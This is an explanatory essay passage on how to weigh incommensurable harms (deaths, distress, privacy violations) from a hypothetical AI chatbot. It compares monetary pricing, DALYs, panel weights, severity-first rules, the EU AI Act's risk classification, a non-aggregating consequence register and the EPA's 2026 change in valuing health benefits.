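One way to combine the harms is to price them. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of a statistical life of 14.2 million dollars for 2025, up from 9.1 million for 2012. This value is based on what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, not on the worth of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay 142 dollars to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay 14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

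Suppose the company also prices a month of serious distress at 10,000 dollars and a conversation read without consent at 400 dollars. The second price has a rough precedent in a case Gasiola and colleagues cite, where an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay 400 euros to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. The yearly losses are then 54.6 million dollars for the Private version, 56.4 million for Reviewed and 87.0 million for Restricted, so the company should choose Private.

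That choice is sensitive to the price put on a privacy violation. The Reviewed version avoids one death but causes 40,000 more privacy violations, so the two versions are equally bad if a violation is priced at 355 dollars. At 300 dollars, Reviewed would be the better choice. Pricing harms also requires assuming that what people would pay measures how bad a harm is, and that enough of any harm can outweigh any other.

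Health economists often use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) instead. They multiply the years people live in poor health by a weight between 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as death, then add the years of life lost to early death. If each death means 50 years of life lost and serious distress has a weight of 0.4, the Private version causes a loss of 150 + 1,200 × 0.4 / 12, or 190 DALYs. Reviewed causes a loss of 140 and Restricted 295, so Reviewed does the least harm by this measure.

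The two methods give distress almost the same value, since 14.2 million dollars for 50 years is about 9,500 dollars for a month at a weight of 0.4. They disagree because DALYs measure only health, which leaves out the 40,000 privacy violations unless they make someone ill. Without the privacy violations, the Reviewed version is at least as good as Private on every other harm, whatever the weight for distress.

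### Weights from a panel

Multi-attribute utility lets people set the exchange rates directly. In its simplest, additive form it works as follows.

1. For each kind of harm, the analyst gives the best version a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, and places the others in proportion. On deaths, Restricted scores 1, Reviewed 0.91 and Private 0.
2. The analyst asks a panel to imagine a version that is worst on everything. The panel says which harm it would most like to move from worst to best, and how much each of the other improvements is worth in comparison.
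3. The analyst scales the answers so that they add up to 1, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

A panel that weights deaths at 0.5, distress at 0.3 and privacy at 0.2 will prefer the Reviewed version, which scores 0.75 against 0.70 for Restricted and 0.50 for Private. A panel that cares more about privacy, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, will prefer Restricted.

The weights apply only to the ranges in the table. The first panel's answers imply that one death is as bad as about 91,000 privacy violations. If its members had ignored the figures and said only how much privacy matters in general, they might have given the same 0.2 for a range of 40 violations, which would make one death as bad as 91 violations. The method also assumes that the harms can be judged separately. That assumption fails if, for example, people mind a privacy violation more when it also distresses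 the user.

### The gravest harm first

Someone who thinks no amount of distress can outweigh a death may want to compare deaths first, using distress and then privacy only to break ties. By this rule the company should choose Restricted, which causes 0.1 fewer deaths a year than Reviewed. Over ten years it would prevent one death and cause an extra 48,000 months of serious distress. It would also protect the privacy of 400,000 conversations, but that doesn't affect the decision.

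Nobody could reliably measure the difference between 1.9 and 2.0 deaths a year, so an estimation error could decide which version the rule prefers. Treating nearly equal numbers of deaths as tied would address this, but it can make the rule's preferences circular. Suppose a difference below 0.3 counts as a tie, and three other versions have these figures.

| Version | Deaths | Months of distress |
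|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1,000 |

Version 2 beats Version 1 and Version 3 beats Version 2 on distress, but Version 1 beats Version 3 on deaths, so the ranking is circular. Grouping deaths into fixed bands avoids this, but the result then depends on where the bands are divided, as it does with the scores for cars.

Assigning an infinite loss to deaths doesn't work either. In a blog post on how developers train AI, Rinesi separates lost profit, losses that could destroy the company and losses that fall on someone else. He grants that a single function could include them all, perhaps with an infinite loss for killing somebody, but calls this "true as mathematics but false in context", partly because training algorithms break down on infinities. The mathematics also fails here, because all three chatbots have some chance of killing someone, so each would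 have an infinite expected loss and the company could not choose between them. For threats to the company's survival, Rinesi advises building a second system that looks only for those threats and can veto the first.

### Severity and probability in the EU AI Act

The AI Act raises the same problem for regulators because it covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Gasiola and colleagues explain that harm to rights is hard to measure because a privacy violation may leave no visible trace, its severity depends partly on how the victim sees it, and one system can affect millions of people. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

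Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking such harms instead. Each time a court decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case, it provides one comparison, and many such decisions could produce a ranking. However, a ranking can't show how many small interferences equal a grave one. Some scholars therefore use grades from low to very high that rise in fixed ratios, but someone then has to justify the ratios.

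Even with agreed measures of probability and severity, an assessor can read the Act's word "combination" in several ways. One is expected loss, and another is to put either severity or probability first. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100 and a regulator is considering three rules for calling a system high-risk:

- *Expected loss.* The product of probability and severity is above 0.5.
- *Severity first.* Severity is at least 50, and then probability is at least 1 in 10,000.
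- *Probability first.* Probability is at least 0.1, and then severity is at least 1.

| System | Probability | Severity | Expected loss | Severity first | Probability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, grave harm | 0.001 | 100 | Not high-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Common, mild harm | 0.5 | 2 | High-risk | Not high-risk | High-risk |

In another reading, called a balancing analysis, the regulator weighs the system's expected risk against the benefits of its purpose, then weighs the risk that regulation would remove against the burden on companies and authorities. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act partly works this way. For example, it bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

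They want regulators to combine balancing with putting severity first. A rule based only on expected loss would rate a grave violation of rights as a minor risk if it were improbable enough, whereas the Act bans some practices however unlikely the harm. Its list of high-risk uses also starts from grave effects, and low probability matters only later, as a reason for an exemption. They add that no benefit can justify a system that violates the core of a fundamental right, because these rights set moral boundaries.

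The moral argument is stronger than the evidence from the Act's bans. The Act bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with some exceptions. This practice interferes with the privacy of everyone it scans, so the probability of that harm is close to 1, and a legislator who multiplied probability by severity could also have banned it. Putting severity first is also hard to reconcile with Gasiola and colleagues' concern about small harms that build up, since a regulator who judged the severity of each social media post separately would stop assessing the platform at the first step.

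They are clearly right that the provider should not choose the rule. In the table, the maker of the first system would argue for expected loss and the maker of the second for severity first, and both would escape regulation. Article 6(3) of the Act gives them a way to try this, since a company whose system is on the high-risk list can declare that the system poses no significant risk. This matters because, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains, the provider of a high-risk system must assess and document its risks, declare that it conforms to the rules and register it in an EU database.

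In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that narrow this loophole. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists four grounds for exemption, such as performing only a narrow procedural task, and notes that a system on the high-risk list is never exempt if it profiles people. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification with a disclaimer or a narrow description of the system's purpose if people will realistically use it for something on the list. These limits cover how a company describes its system but not how it calculates risk, for which Gasiola and colleagues found no official method. The European standard on AI risk management was also still a draft in May. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such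 as machinery, which leaves some time to settle on a method.

### A register that is never summed

The remaining option is to leave the harms in their own units. Srivastava does this in R-BED, a framework that nobody has yet tested in practice. Its "Consequence Register" has 12 categories, including physical safety, privacy, psychological harm, and dignity and autonomy. For each possible harm, the assessor records whom it would affect, how severe, widespread, long-lasting and reversible it would be, and how much of it is tolerable. The assessor never calculates an overall score. If a harm can only be graded by severity, the assessor can estimate the probability that it reaches a given grade.

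The register still leads to decisions, because some entries can block a release. Any severe or irreversible harm counts as "high-consequence" and requires stronger evidence, even if the company has good controls against it. A company also can't offset a prohibited outcome with business benefits. In Srivastava's invented example, a customer-service agent can issue refunds, and one prohibited outcome is an unauthorised refund. Tests of the controls go well, but the company has no evidence from realistic use about unauthorised refunds. It may therefore run only a limited trial, on 5 percent of requests for 30 days, however much money the agent would save.

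Suppose the company sets yearly limits for the chatbot of 2.5 deaths, 2,000 months of serious distress and 10,000 conversations read without consent. Each version then breaks one limit, so the company can't release any of them unchanged.

| Method | Private | Reviewed | Restricted | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, in millions of dollars | 54.6 | 56.4 | 87.0 | Private |
| DALYs | 190 | 140 | 295 | Reviewed |
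| First panel's score (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Reviewed |
| Second panel's score (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.80 | Restricted |
| Gravest harm first (deaths) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | Restricted |
| Profile with limits | Too many deaths | Too many privacy violations | Too much distress | None |

Without the limits, assessors can use a profile to rule out a version only if another version is at least as good on every harm and better on at least one. None of the three versions beats another in this way. Srivastava acknowledges that refusing to price harms restricts how they can be aggregated, and that assessors may disagree about the grades.

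### The price behind every decision

An economist can object that a company that refuses to set a price on a harm still implies one by its choices. If the company releases the Reviewed version instead of Private, it accepts 40,000 privacy violations to avoid one death, which values a violation at no more than 355 dollars. Choosing Private values a violation at 355 dollars or more. R-BED also implies exchange rates between harms, because when a company can't afford to monitor every danger, Srivastava has it pay to monitor the most urgent ones first, in a fixed order based partly on the severity of the harm.

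The objection is correct, but an implied price contains much less information than the profile. A single decision gives only an upper or lower bound on the price, so choosing Reviewed is consistent with valuing a violation at 300 dollars or at nothing. The price also doesn't show what kind of harm is involved, which matters when looking for a remedy. Staff who read conversations without consent violate a right, and the company could fix that by asking users first. If enough users agreed, the company would have a version with about two deaths a year and few violations, which might meet all three limits. Someone who saw only that the Reviewed version costs 56.4 million dollars would have no reason to think of this. Readers who have the profile can also apply their own prices, as a privacy regulator and a health ministry might want to.

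A profile of harms can mislead if only some of them are given a money value. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency thought the old figures conveyed too much certainty, and it would still report how much pollution a rule prevents. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Marshall Burke, who said the government now put zero value on human life. An EPA spokesperson replied that the agency can value a benefit without pricing it.

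The spokesperson's reply is right in principle, because the 1993 executive order on federal rulemaking tells agencies to consider costs and benefits that are hard to quantify as well as those they can measure. But the agency still reports the costs to industry in dollars. In *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, McCabe (2026), a former EPA official, argues that decision makers have therefore lost any clear way to compare those costs with the benefits to health. The agency had estimated that an earlier rule on fine particles could prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032. At its former value of about 11.7 million dollars per death prevented, that benefit would be worth some 53 billion dollars. A reader who sees the costs in dollars but the pollution only in tonnes can easily treat the health benefits as zero.

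The main drawback of never setting a weight for privacy violations relative to deaths is that decisions become inconsistent. Suppose one department of the chatbot company accepts 40,000 privacy violations to prevent one death, while another refuses to accept 10,000 to prevent one death. If both reversed their decisions, the company would still prevent one death, but with 30,000 fewer violations. Using the same weight in both departments would have prevented those extra violations.

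The second department might have a good reason for refusing, such as that its 10,000 conversations were with children or that the law forbids anyone to read them. The two sets of violations would then be different harms, and a single price for both would be wrong. The company can check for such reasons by keeping the profiles, working out the price each decision implies and asking the departments to explain any large difference.
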